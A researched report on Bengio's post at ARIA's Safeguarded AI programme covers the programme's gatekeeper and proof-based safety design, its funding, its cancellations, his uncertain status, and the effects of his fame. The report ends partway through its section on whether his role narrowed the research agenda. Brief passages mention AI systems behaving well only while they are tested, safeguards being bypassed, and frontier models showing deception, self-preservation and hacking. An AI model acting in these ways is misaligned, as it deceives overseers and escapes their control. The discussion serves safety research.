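# Yoshua Bengio as Scientific Director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

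## The programme Bengio joined

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", designed the programme and initially ran it. In the launch announcement, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he set the goal of making AI systems as dependable as nuclear power and passenger aviation, with £59 million to spend over four years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, joined him as Scientific Director in August 2024. ARIA said Bengio would provide scientific and strategic advice.

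### ARIA and its Programme Directors

Parliament created ARIA by an Act of 2022. The agency borrows ARPA's practice of giving one technical expert a budget, an ambitious goal and a good deal of freedom; ARPA is the American research agency. According to its website, ARIA has £800 million in funding and is sponsored by the government's science department. The UK government's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) grants the agency "maximum autonomy over its research and project choice" and lets it, rather than ministers, choose its programmes.

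Within ARIA, much of that freedom passes to the Programme Directors. They serve fixed terms of three to five years, and the agency began recruiting them by asking candidates what research programme they would build with £50 million, according to PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed*. According to ARIA's *How we're working*, a director picks a broad area that looks likely to yield breakthroughs, designs a programme within it, and then selects and funds the projects. Under the rules in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for teams to work on applications, directors hear from expert reviewers, justify their selections internally and step aside where they have a conflict of interest. They still set the research direction, so Safeguarded AI was a bet on one family of methods before Bengio held any post in it. That matters for any later claim that his arrival narrowed the research.

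### Bengio before the appointment

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. He became known for his work on deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple units learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Today's language models all work this way. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. According to his website, he is also the most-cited living scientist in any discipline.

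In 2023 Bengio began warning publicly about the dangers of AI. He signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and in October he published "AI and catastrophic risk" in the *Journal of Democracy*. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, cited both. Bengio has since said that he came to see the drive towards AI agents, systems that pursue goals on their own, as a danger to future generations. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence on AI risks. Its 2026 edition drew on more than 100 experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

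Bengio and Dalrymple were collaborators before Bengio's appointment. At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark discovered how similar their plans for safe AI were. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names that discovery as a key reason the paper was written. It came out in May 2024, three months before Bengio took the post.

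### Why testing seemed insufficient

Dalrymple's thesis starts from two ways of checking a model before release. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a fixed list of questions and sample its answers, and the developer releases it if a small enough share of them are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing unsafe.

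Dalrymple objected that both methods are informative when they find a problem but reveal very little otherwise. A clean result covers only the questions testers thought to ask. Users will ask others, and they will also build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly in ways no tester tried. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed to ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also raised the more worrying possibility that a capable system might recognise the signs of a test and behave well only during tests.

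They thought testing had some value. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads. But once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. Conditions would then no longer be similar, and the old figure would not apply.

Dalrymple instead wanted a limit on the probability of harm across an infinite family of starting conditions. Nobody can test all of those conditions one by one, but mathematicians routinely prove results about infinite families.

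### The gatekeeper

The programme's original goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that assesses and limits the risks of other AI systems. Dalrymple proposed building it mostly from frontier AI, the most capable models available. One adapted model would help human experts describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and specify which outcomes are acceptable. Another would search for a proof that a given AI system stays within those limits. Special training would turn a powerful model into a controller suited to such proofs.

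Dalrymple argued that nobody has to trust the AI that does the proving, because finding a proof can take great ingenuity but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. The AI therefore has to produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simple and separately verified program can check. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the machine-learning team, applied this idea to a highly advanced system that would be too unsafe to deploy directly. The system would work inside a secure box and produce solutions to particular tasks with certificates attached.

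### Guaranteed safe AI, with a power grid as the example

The May 2024 paper gave the wider family of methods a name and a definition. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, an Oxford researcher, led the drafting, and Bengio was one of six core authors among the other fifteen. By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to what it does, which must cover every future effect that bears on safety and should err on the side of caution where that is feasible;
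- a *safety specification*, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, which should reflect society's view of tolerable risk and ideally come out of collective deliberation;
- a *verifier*, the procedure that checks that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

"Guarantee" here can mean a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing power grows. Dalrymple and colleagues graded verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserved the label of strong guarantees for levels 8 and above. In a revised version of his thesis, Dalrymple also accepted level 7 methods, which search for the most likely failures first and would cover every case only if they ran forever.

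Grid balancing was one of the demonstrations Dalrymple had in mind, and the definition fits it well, though neither the paper nor the thesis works through it in detail. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If it doesn't, the frequency of the current drifts, equipment disconnects itself and people lose power. ARIA puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion. Suppose an AI controller takes over setting the output of power stations and batteries.

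The world model describes how the grid reacts to each instruction, including how quickly a gas plant can raise its output, how much current a line can carry, and how fast a battery drains. It represents wind and demand as probabilities estimated from past data. Some things have no sensible probability, such as whether a human operator will override the controller in an emergency. For these, the modellers list every plausible outcome, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The result is a class of models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's first call for proposals, defined correctness as keeping the probability of harm below the agreed limit for every model in the class.

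The safety specification forbids certain outcomes. It might require, to use an invented figure, that the chance of any line overloading within the next hour stay below one in a million. The controller's task is to run the grid cheaply, and the specification only limits how it does so. Dalrymple's sample specification counts harm to a person only if that person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Under that rule, a storm that would have cut the power anyway does not count against the controller.

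The verifier then has to establish a statement of roughly this form, for every model in the class:

if condition A holds at time t₀, then P(B at time t₁) ≤ p

In the grid case, A might be "every line is carrying less than 90% of its limit", B "some line is overloaded", and p one in a million. If the check succeeds, the controller is allowed to run. If it fails, the verifier may return a counterexample, such as a windless evening with one line out of service, which engineers can add to the controller's training.

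The proof is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. If the modellers assumed that home batteries behave independently, and a software update then made a hundred thousand of them start charging in the same minute, there could be a blackout even though the proof is mathematically valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple way of allowing for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a controller with a proof of safety over n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a grid controller acts once a minute, and its model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong each time, the assurance is about 98.6% over a day (1,440 steps) and about 65% over thirty days. The one in a million in the specification is negligible by comparison. The value of ε cannot be proved, so somebody has to estimate it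 from experience, which brings back some of the dependence on testing that the approach was meant to reduce.

Operators can limit the damage by deploying the controller for a short period and verifying it again before the next one. They can compare incoming measurements with the model's predictions and remove the AI from control when the two diverge. Since a live grid can't be left without control, they would also need a trustworthy backup controller to bring it to a safe state. These precautions help most with errors that show up in the measurements early enough to act on.

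A more basic objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues replied that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people see and challenge them. This seems right for a grid, since engineers already model grids and a regulator could check the assumptions. They also replied that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read, whereas Dalrymple's thesis required teams of humans to audit the models. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves concede that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability.

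### From a working grid to an agreement

Dalrymple hoped that useful deployments, such as a better-run grid, with billions of pounds at stake, would convince scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical. That could then lead to the larger goal, an agreement among governments and companies to run the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

Dalrymple framed the argument as a game between two players, each deciding whether to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems or to carry on with mainstream development. How much value restraint preserves depends on how many years it lasts and what share of unconstrained AI's profits the guaranteed systems can earn in the meantime. He estimated that these are currently perceived as 30 years and 3%, and thought a successful programme could shift the perception to 13 years and 6%. At his discount rate of 5.33% a year, restraint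 would then preserve about 54% of the total value instead of about 23%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter wait. He concluded that this shift would move the players from a deadlock, where neither wants an agreement, to a stag hunt, where each does best to cooperate as long as the other does.

The conclusion depends on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. In Dalrymple's own analysis, if they rate the chance of an accident low enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from an agreement but each has reason to break it. So a technical success would not be enough unless both players also saw mainstream AI as dangerous.

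A grid is also far removed from the dangers that motivated the programme. The most ambitious aim in ARIA's first call was a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A network of safeguarding AI systems would use this model to keep all other AI systems, and one another, in check. Dalrymple looked for demonstrations where the science was settled and the behaviour predictable. That was sensible for a four-year programme, but success on a grid would therefore have been fairly weak evidence about harder cases.

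### The three areas and their budgets

Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each meant to answer a claim he expected from sceptics.

The tooling area (TA1, originally "Scaffolding") addressed the claim that nobody can specify formally what safety means in the real world. Mathematicians would design a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for software teams, developers would turn that language into tools that experts without advanced mathematics could use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call on "sociotechnical integration", covered work by social scientists on how the public and other affected groups might settle acceptable levels of risk. All of this was to be open to everyone.

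The machine-learning area (TA2) addressed the claim that AI with proofs attached could never compete economically. A single non-profit organisation was to build the AI components of the gatekeeper under tight security. Dalrymple wanted secrecy because a recipe for AI that reliably meets any specification would also work for a malicious specification. ARIA warned applicants that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence.

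The applications area (TA3) addressed the claim that nobody would use such systems even if they worked. About ten teams would study the needs of particular industries, and two to four would go on to build products. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using one of these products in practice by 2028.

| Area | Work | Planned funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Theory | up to £3.5m in the first year, then an estimated £1.9m | ARIA, April 2024 |
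| Tooling | Software and interfaces | £14.2m | ARIA, February 2025 |
| Tooling | Sociotechnical integration | £3.4m, then £1m | ARIA, October 2024 |
| Machine learning | Preparing full proposals, then one research organisation | £1m, then £18m | ARIA, April 2025 |
| Applications | Pilot projects, then products | £5.4m, then £8.4m (£8.2m elsewhere in the same call) | ARIA, August 2024 |

These plans add up to about £57 million of the £59 million, with roughly £24 million for tooling, £19 million for machine learning and £14 million for applications. The largest planned award by far was £18 million for the machine-learning organisation. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning area without making that award, and has repurposed the applications area, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page.

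## What the Scientific Director was asked to do, and what became of the post

ARIA announced on 7 August 2024, in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, that Bengio would work with the programme's staff and the researchers it funded, giving "scientific and strategic advice across the full programme". He would concentrate on the applications and machine-learning areas. One of those areas has since been redirected and the other has ended, so little remains of the job ARIA announced, whether or not Bengio still has the title.

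### An adviser without a laboratory

The title "Scientific Director" is slightly misleading, because Safeguarded AI had no laboratory for Bengio to run. It pays outside teams, and the Programme Director decides what to pay them for. Bengio was also Scientific Director of Mila, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), and he now holds the same title at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025. Both of those, by contrast, are research organisations with their own scientists.

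Bengio doesn't seem to have had a seat on a board either. In *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio joins UK's Safeguarded AI programme*, a report for the trade publication *Computing*, Leonard wrote that he had "joined the board" of the project. But Leonard also quoted ARIA's description of Bengio as "supporting the work led by" Dalrymple, and ARIA's announcement mentioned no board. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) and *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) don't list him among the agency's Board members or external advisers. In its corporate plan for 2025, ARIA counted him among people "working alongside our programmes".

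ARIA did not state the length of term, hours or pay in the announcement or in the later calls for proposals that mention the post, so it is unclear whether Bengio was paid.

### No formal vote on grants

ARIA set out how it would choose teams for the machine-learning area. The Programme Director and a technical member of staff first screened each proposal independently, and rejected it for poor quality only if both agreed. The Programme Director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, then assessed the remaining proposals and met to discuss them. These experts gave scores and recommendations but could not advance or reject any proposal. The Programme Director recommended a selection and defended it at a formal meeting, and the chief executive gave final approval.

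The Scientific Director has no role in this procedure. Bengio could have served as one of the experts, but ARIA did not describe him as one in its calls for the machine-learning area. He could also have influenced Dalrymple, who had the power to recommend, but public documents rarely record that kind of advice.

The rules on conflicts of interest have a similar gap. A Programme Director who stepped aside because of a conflict could not see the proposal, and another Programme Director led its evaluation. Reviewers with conflicts also had to step aside, so the rule would have covered Bengio if he had reviewed proposals. It did not obviously cover someone who advised the programme and met applicants without reviewing their proposals. On the form for the £18 million award, ARIA asked applicants about conflicts "with the programme director". In May 2024, before Bengio's appointment, ARIA's public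 register of interests covered Board members, committee members and Programme Directors.

A public rule for advisers would have been useful, though none of this is evidence that a conflict arose. A prominent researcher is likely to have taught or worked with some of the people who apply for money in his field, and Bengio also launched his own nonprofit, LawZero, in the month that ARIA opened its call for one. The timing is no reason to think LawZero applied, and as a Montreal organisation it would have needed a separate British entity to be eligible.

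### What Bengio is known to have done

The public record of his work is short. He and Dalrymple gave a joint interview to *MIT Technology Review*, which ARIA linked to in its announcement. He also recorded a conversation with Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist, about the plans for the machine-learning area. Adam Marblestone moderated it.

His most specific duty appears in the April 2025 call for the machine-learning area. ARIA offered each team it funded in the first phase at least two meetings with Dalrymple and Bengio, of about 90 minutes each, to discuss the team's thinking. Two meetings with each of the maximum five teams would have taken 15 hours over three and a half months. Teams that missed the deadline could submit a shorter proposal until 17 August. They could not get first-phase money, but if ARIA liked the proposal, they could meet the programme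 team, including the Scientific Director. The number of these meetings that took place is not public.

### The planned £18 million nonprofit

Those teams were competing to set up the organisation that would do all of the machine-learning work. ARIA had begun looking for founders in the month it appointed Bengio. Its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) invited interest from individuals and existing organisations, and promised them the support of the programme team, "in particular" Dalrymple and Bengio. A later version, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, repeated the promise and gave the grant as £18 million.

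ARIA was trying to create an unusual institution. It cared as much about who would control the technology as about who could build it, because the technology could be misused. It excluded for-profit companies, and universities that wanted to host the work directly, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. An AI company could still set up an affiliated nonprofit and lend it money or a brand, as long as the nonprofit had its own board and legal structure.

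The board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large. ARIA seems to have wavered on how strict to be. In its later request for expressions of interest, it asked only for a "single organisation" whose board had this as its "key mission". By April 2025 it had gone back to asking for a nonprofit whose board had this as its sole mission.

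Applicants also had to explain how they would make nonprofit status as hard as possible to undo and how they would stop inventions from leaving the organisation through a restructuring or spin-off. ARIA kept the right to share the outline of a team's governance ideas with competing teams, so that the winner could use the best of them. It planned to have social scientists from the tooling area look for weaknesses in how the nonprofit decided what to release.

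In the first phase, each team was to put the equivalent of one or two full-time people to work on a full proposal. ARIA later reported funding "a handful" of teams. On 25 June 2025 it opened the call for the £18 million itself to both these teams and newcomers, with a deadline of 1 October. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on the organisational ones. They needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and ideally letters from the people they hoped to hire.

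The winner would work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. A new organisation would have had to recruit first-rate machine-learning researchers, protect its work against theft and produce results within two years, which was a lot to ask for about £9 million a year from ARIA.

ARIA did not name Bengio in the June call, but its *Phase 1* (2025), a notice dated the following day, still offered late applicants a meeting with the team, including the Scientific Director.

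### The cancellation

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, on 28 November 2025, eleven days after applicants were due to receive ARIA's decision.

His main reason was the pace of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and tests by METR, which measures AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the abilities that the nonprofit was meant to develop to appear soon in mainstream models anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, and he thought he would probably select "zero successful teams".

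Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late. He mentioned his doubts to Ammann and to Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who also agreed.

Bengio does not appear in this account, although the machine-learning area was one of the two he was supposed to focus on. Dalrymple was recalling two conversations in a short interview, and Bengio could have advised him before or after either of them. The account fits the formal division of power, in which the Programme Director recommends and the chief executive approves.

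Dalrymple's reasoning is more convincing about the technology than about the institution. If general-purpose models learn to write world models and search for proofs, ARIA has less need to pay a team to train a model to do this. But ARIA had also wanted an organisation that would set new standards of governance and security, and better models from AI companies would not create one. Dalrymple did not discuss the loss of that organisation in the interview.

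The loss was also practical, because the nonprofit was supposed to approve the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in the late summer of 2027. ARIA's new thesis of May 2026 listed how to maintain and govern the tools after the programme ends as an unanswered question.

### Cybersecurity and a new Programme Director

Soon afterwards, in early 2026, ARIA dropped the applications area's second phase, which would have turned the best pilot projects into products. The existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains.

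ARIA explained that the pilots were originally meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to the public as a general-purpose chatbot. That plan made most sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models out of public hands, and ARIA now considered that hope disproved. It decided to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it thought guarantees were most urgently needed.

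Dalrymple had already suggested, as a first demonstration, a firewall mathematically proven to work as specified. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks. HACMS, an American military research programme led by Kathleen Fisher, had shown a decade earlier that software with such proofs could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even on a helicopter. But the work needed for such proofs grew too quickly with the size of the software, and ARIA hoped AI could now do much of it. Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

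ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, well above the roughly £14 million it first planned for all applications. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under a further call that is still open, ARIA plans to have teams build software in eight-week cycles while a separate partner tries to break it.

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as Programme Director in 2026, and Dalrymple became Technical Advisor, a change ARIA described as his decision. Ammann was an obvious successor because she had helped to run the programme since before its launch.

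In her thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million for the nonprofit to the tooling area. She also wrote that the programme was changing direction partly because a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, a reason Dalrymple had not mentioned in November. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient by helping people use AI to produce software and other systems that come with proofs. Ammann kept energy grids and supply chains as possible later applications. The programme is still due to finish at the end of 2027.

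### Whether Bengio still holds the post

Bengio's current status is uncertain. The notice of 26 June 2025 appears to be ARIA's last precisely dated reference to him as Scientific Director. Ammann does not mention him in her thesis. As of November 2026, ARIA's web page for the programme lists Dalrymple as Technical Advisor but does not list Bengio. Bengio's website lists his posts at LawZero, Mila and the Université de Montréal and a United Nations advisory role, but nothing at ARIA.

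His own biography is weak evidence, because accounts of his career often leave ARIA out. Mila omitted it in January 2025, between two ARIA documents that name him as Scientific Director. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), a set of slides for a European conference on financial risk, omitted it on 3 September, while the £18 million call was still open. His absence from the list of advisers in ARIA's latest annual report also means little, since he was missing the year before.

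The programme's web page deserves more weight because it lists one adviser but not the other. Even so, ARIA presents the list as the "core team" that supports its Programme Directors, and a professor in Montreal who gives occasional advice might not count as part of it.

Neither ARIA nor Bengio appears to have announced a departure. He may have left quietly, or the post may have lapsed when ARIA gave up the work he was meant to advise on. He may also still hold the post and have little to do.

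## Whether a famous scientist brings credibility and talent

Bengio's reputation might have helped Safeguarded AI even if he gave it very little advice. A famous appointee can attract press coverage, convince outsiders that the approach is more likely to work than they had thought, and draw able people who otherwise would not have joined. Press coverage is the easiest of these effects to see and probably the least valuable, since a programme can get plenty of it without convincing or recruiting anyone.

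### Press attention

The appointment attracted attention. *MIT Technology Review* interviewed Bengio and Dalrymple together, and Leonard opened his report in *Computing* with Bengio's Turing Award. ARIA used the announcement to invite applications from people working on energy systems, clinical trials and telecommunications networks, and to ask for expressions of interest from anyone who might help set up the machine-learning nonprofit.

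There is good evidence that a well-known name attracts attention. Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack studied proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Its announcements sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al.", more or less at random. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) reports that people were less likely to download a proposal when the abbreviation hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one. This effect may not extend to ARIA, which needed people to spend years building an organisation rather than a few seconds downloading a document.

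### The credibility argument

ARIA had committed its money before Bengio arrived and did not need his endorsement to fund the programme, but it still needed the confidence of other funders, companies that might use the results and, eventually, governments.

Most of these people could not judge the approach for themselves. The argument is that they could sensibly treat Bengio's endorsement as evidence, provided it was informed and independent. Safeguarded AI was supposed to produce certificates that anyone could check without trusting an expert, but nobody can check a research plan that way, so at the start outsiders had to rely on experts' opinions.

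Investors do seem to treat a famous scientist's affiliation with a company as a sign of its quality. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) cites a study by Higgins, Stephan and Thursby of companies going public, in which a Nobel laureate's affiliation served as such a signal and mattered more when other evidence of quality was weak.

Azoulay and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether scientists do the same. They studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that gives large budgets to leading biomedical scientists. They looked only at articles written before the scientists were appointed, which the extra money could not have improved. They paired 3,636 of these with articles by winners of early-career prizes, matching them on journal, year, number of authors, the scientist's place in the author list and citations so far. If readers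 had judged the articles only on content, both articles in each pair should have continued to be cited at the same rate.

Articles published two or more years before an investigator's appointment showed no clear gain on average. Articles from the year just before it gained about 24 extra citations over the following decade, while comparable articles averaged 68. Among these recent articles, novel ones gained about 2.3 extra citations a year and the rest about 0.8. The gain was much larger for less-cited investigators (about 2.9 a year) than for widely cited ones (about 0.3).

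Bengio's appointment could make a difference even though he was already famous, because he was conferring status on the programme. Safeguarded AI had a lot to gain because it was new, combined several distant fields and had no results yet. The comparison with the Hughes committee is loose, though. Citations come from fellow scientists, who may cite an article without agreeing with it. Bengio was also partly endorsing his own work, while the Hughes committee was judging other people's.

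In its announcement, ARIA wrote that Bengio's research agenda "aligns closely" with the programme, and that the May 2024 paper he co-wrote describes both. That made him well suited to the job, but it also means that the paper and the appointment are not two separate endorsements. Bengio could have worked on almost anything, so his decision to work on the programme was some evidence in its favour, though anyone who had seen his name on the paper already had most of that evidence.

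In an open letter published by the news site *Transformer*, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings about AI for a long time because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. That work was deep learning, but a safety researcher can become just as attached to his own solution, and this can distort his judgement too. It counts in Bengio's favour that he publicly changed his mind about his life's work.

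Bengio's endorsement was better informed on some questions than on others. His expertise is in machine learning, not in formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications. A verification specialist would be a better judge of whether anyone can specify safety for a power grid and check a proof of it before the calculations become unmanageable. But Dalrymple was relying on AI to do work that had always been too laborious for people, and ARIA asked Bengio to concentrate partly on the machine-learning area. Few people were better placed to judge whether an AI model could learn to write world models and search for proofs. His opinion was much less informative on whether those world models would be accurate enough.

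Bengio's reputation has not persuaded everyone who follows AI risk closely. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin", but admitted that few others who focus on catastrophic risks shared it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, told listeners that not everyone was sold on his proposal. Both interviews concerned Scientist AI, Bengio's own agenda, so they are only indirect evidence about ARIA's programme, but they suggest that a famous name is less persuasive to people who can assess the idea for themselves.

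### Whether an adviser attracts people as a colleague does

The talent argument is that good researchers like to work with outstanding ones, so hiring a star should make it easier to hire others. Agrawal and colleagues tested this using data from 1980 to 2008 on 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada. They defined a star as a scientist in the top 10% by citation-weighted publications. They compared departments before and after their first star arrived, using departments that had not hired one as controls.

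After a star arrived, a department's output per scientist rose by about 46%, not counting the star's own work. Most of the gain came from newcomers. Later recruits were about 64% better on average, judged by their earlier publications, although departments recruited only slightly more people than before. Scientists already in the department did not become more productive overall. Those working on topics related to the star's did, but they were a small minority, and the others may have had fewer resources as a result.

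Agrawal and colleagues treat these figures as suggestive, because departments do not hire stars at random. A department might hire one just as it gets new funding, or a star might negotiate jobs for particular people. The researchers checked for some of this and found that departments were not already improving before the star came, and that developmental biology at the same universities showed no similar jump.

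Two of their results look encouraging for ARIA. Departments outside the top 25 gained the most, and ARIA was a new agency with little reputation in AI research. Stars also raised the quality of recruits more than the number of recruits, which would suit a programme that wanted one excellent team.

But these stars joined departments that had jobs to fill, and worked near their recruits. Bengio stayed in Montreal, and ARIA offered each first-phase team about three hours of meetings with him and Dalrymple. An adviser can make introductions, comment on a draft or lend his name from anywhere, but other benefits seem to require regular contact. Agrawal and colleagues cite Mas and Moretti's study of a retail firm, in which a highly productive worker raised the output only of colleagues who saw that worker day to day. Research is very different from retail work, but in the biology departments, too,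 much of the gain for existing staff was associated with writing papers with the star.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that better communication technology is leading star scientists to collaborate more with people elsewhere, which would make them less valuable to their local colleagues. A remote adviser would then be at less of a disadvantage, but he would still need to have time for the work.

Bengio's name was also unlikely to appeal equally to everyone the programme needed. In the biology study, the average quality of recruits who had cited the star rose by 417%, compared with 53% for other recruits, though the absolute gains were similar because the first group started from a much lower base. Most deep-learning researchers have probably cited Bengio, but many of the mathematicians ARIA wanted for the tooling area would have had less reason to.

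### Why the cancelled award proves little

ARIA never chose a team for the £18 million award, but this doesn't show that Bengio's name failed to attract good enough applicants. The main reason Dalrymple gave was the pace of AI progress, which could have led ARIA to the same decision even if the applicants were excellent.

Even if the applicants were weak, Bengio's limited ability to attract applicants would be only one explanation. The grant would not have paid for much frontier machine learning work, and some of the winner's staff would probably have had to move to Britain. Unlike AI companies, a nonprofit could not offer them shares, and its founders would have had to accept a board with the final say over what they released.

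The number of applications alone would not settle the question, because ARIA began looking for founders in the month it announced Bengio's appointment, so there is no earlier period without him for comparison. It would be more useful to ask applicants whether they would have applied without him, and to ask people who considered applying but didn't why they decided against it.

### LawZero as a comparison

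LawZero is the closest thing to a Bengio-led version of ARIA's planned nonprofit. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025, about three weeks before ARIA's call opened. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio said he was responding to evidence of deception, hacking and self-preservation in frontier models, and wanted an organisation that put safety ahead of commercial pressures.

LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, slightly more than the value of ARIA's £18 million at the time, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. By January 2026 the Gates Foundation was also a backer, Fortune reported, and Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chaired the board. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced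 that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to use the money for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

Bengio can clearly attract money and staff to an organisation he leads, but it is harder to say how much of this is due to his fame. Azoulay and colleagues first measured the benefit of a Hughes appointment by comparing investigators with similarly accomplished scientists. When they also limited the comparison to articles from the same journal, more than a third of the apparent benefit disappeared. LawZero's backers may likewise have given money partly because they liked the proposal, and not only because of Bengio's name. Canada had an obvious interest in supporting a laboratory in Montreal, and by September 2026 AI agents from leading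 companies had hacked outside organisations, which made safer alternatives more appealing.

LawZero also competed with ARIA for Bengio's time. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that he would be LawZero's president and scientific director and lead its researchers. He now shares the presidency, according to his website, though he has other posts too. In mid-2025, a machine-learning researcher who wanted to work with Bengio on safety could apply to LawZero and have him as a boss, or help found a British nonprofit and have him as an occasional adviser. In late October, while applicants for the £18 million were waiting for ARIA's decision, Bengio (2025) reposted a notice that LawZero was "growing fast" and looking for staff.

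Agrawal and colleagues thought that star hires mostly redistributed talent, since the better recruits a department gained would otherwise have gone to another department. If LawZero hired people who would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere, the field would gain much less than LawZero did.

### The appeal to company staff

In his letter of October 2026, Bengio tried to recruit from the frontier companies instead. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on" his work, and told them that if they truly prioritised safety, it was time to leave. He argued that the companies' safety work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it could conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He wrote that LawZero had no shareholders to answer to and had a plan to secure billions more in funding, but that it and similar groups lacked "time,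 and people like you".

Bengio acknowledged the main reason to stay, that people inside these companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside. If the most safety-minded employees leave, their colleagues may also carry on with fewer objections. His advice to leave is right only if employees can achieve more outside than by influencing a company from within, and that probably differs a great deal between a junior engineer and someone who can delay a release.

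The appeal also suggests that LawZero still lacked some of the people it wanted, despite its famous founder and more than $200 million in new commitments, although most growing organisations would say the same. Not everyone who leaves a frontier company joins a safety nonprofit. Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month earlier and, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), had decided to leave the industry altogether.

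## Whether the appointment narrowed the research agenda

If Bengio's name attracts money and people, it probably attracts them to the kind of research he favours. The worry is agenda convergence, in which people, money and prestige concentrate on one research approach or a few closely related ones. That could do harm if nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work.

Co-authorship is only weak evidence of convergence, since people can sign a joint paper and go back to different work. Convergence can also be justified, as when researchers try several approaches and drop those that fail. It is more worrying when they converge before anyone has much evidence about which approaches work.

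### The case for worrying

Dalrymple, Bengio and Ammann co-wrote the May 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, and all three have worked on ARIA's programme to develop it. So a small group defined a framework, directed public money to it and advised on how to spend that money. Newcomers tend to follow money and well-known names, so other approaches may lose people.

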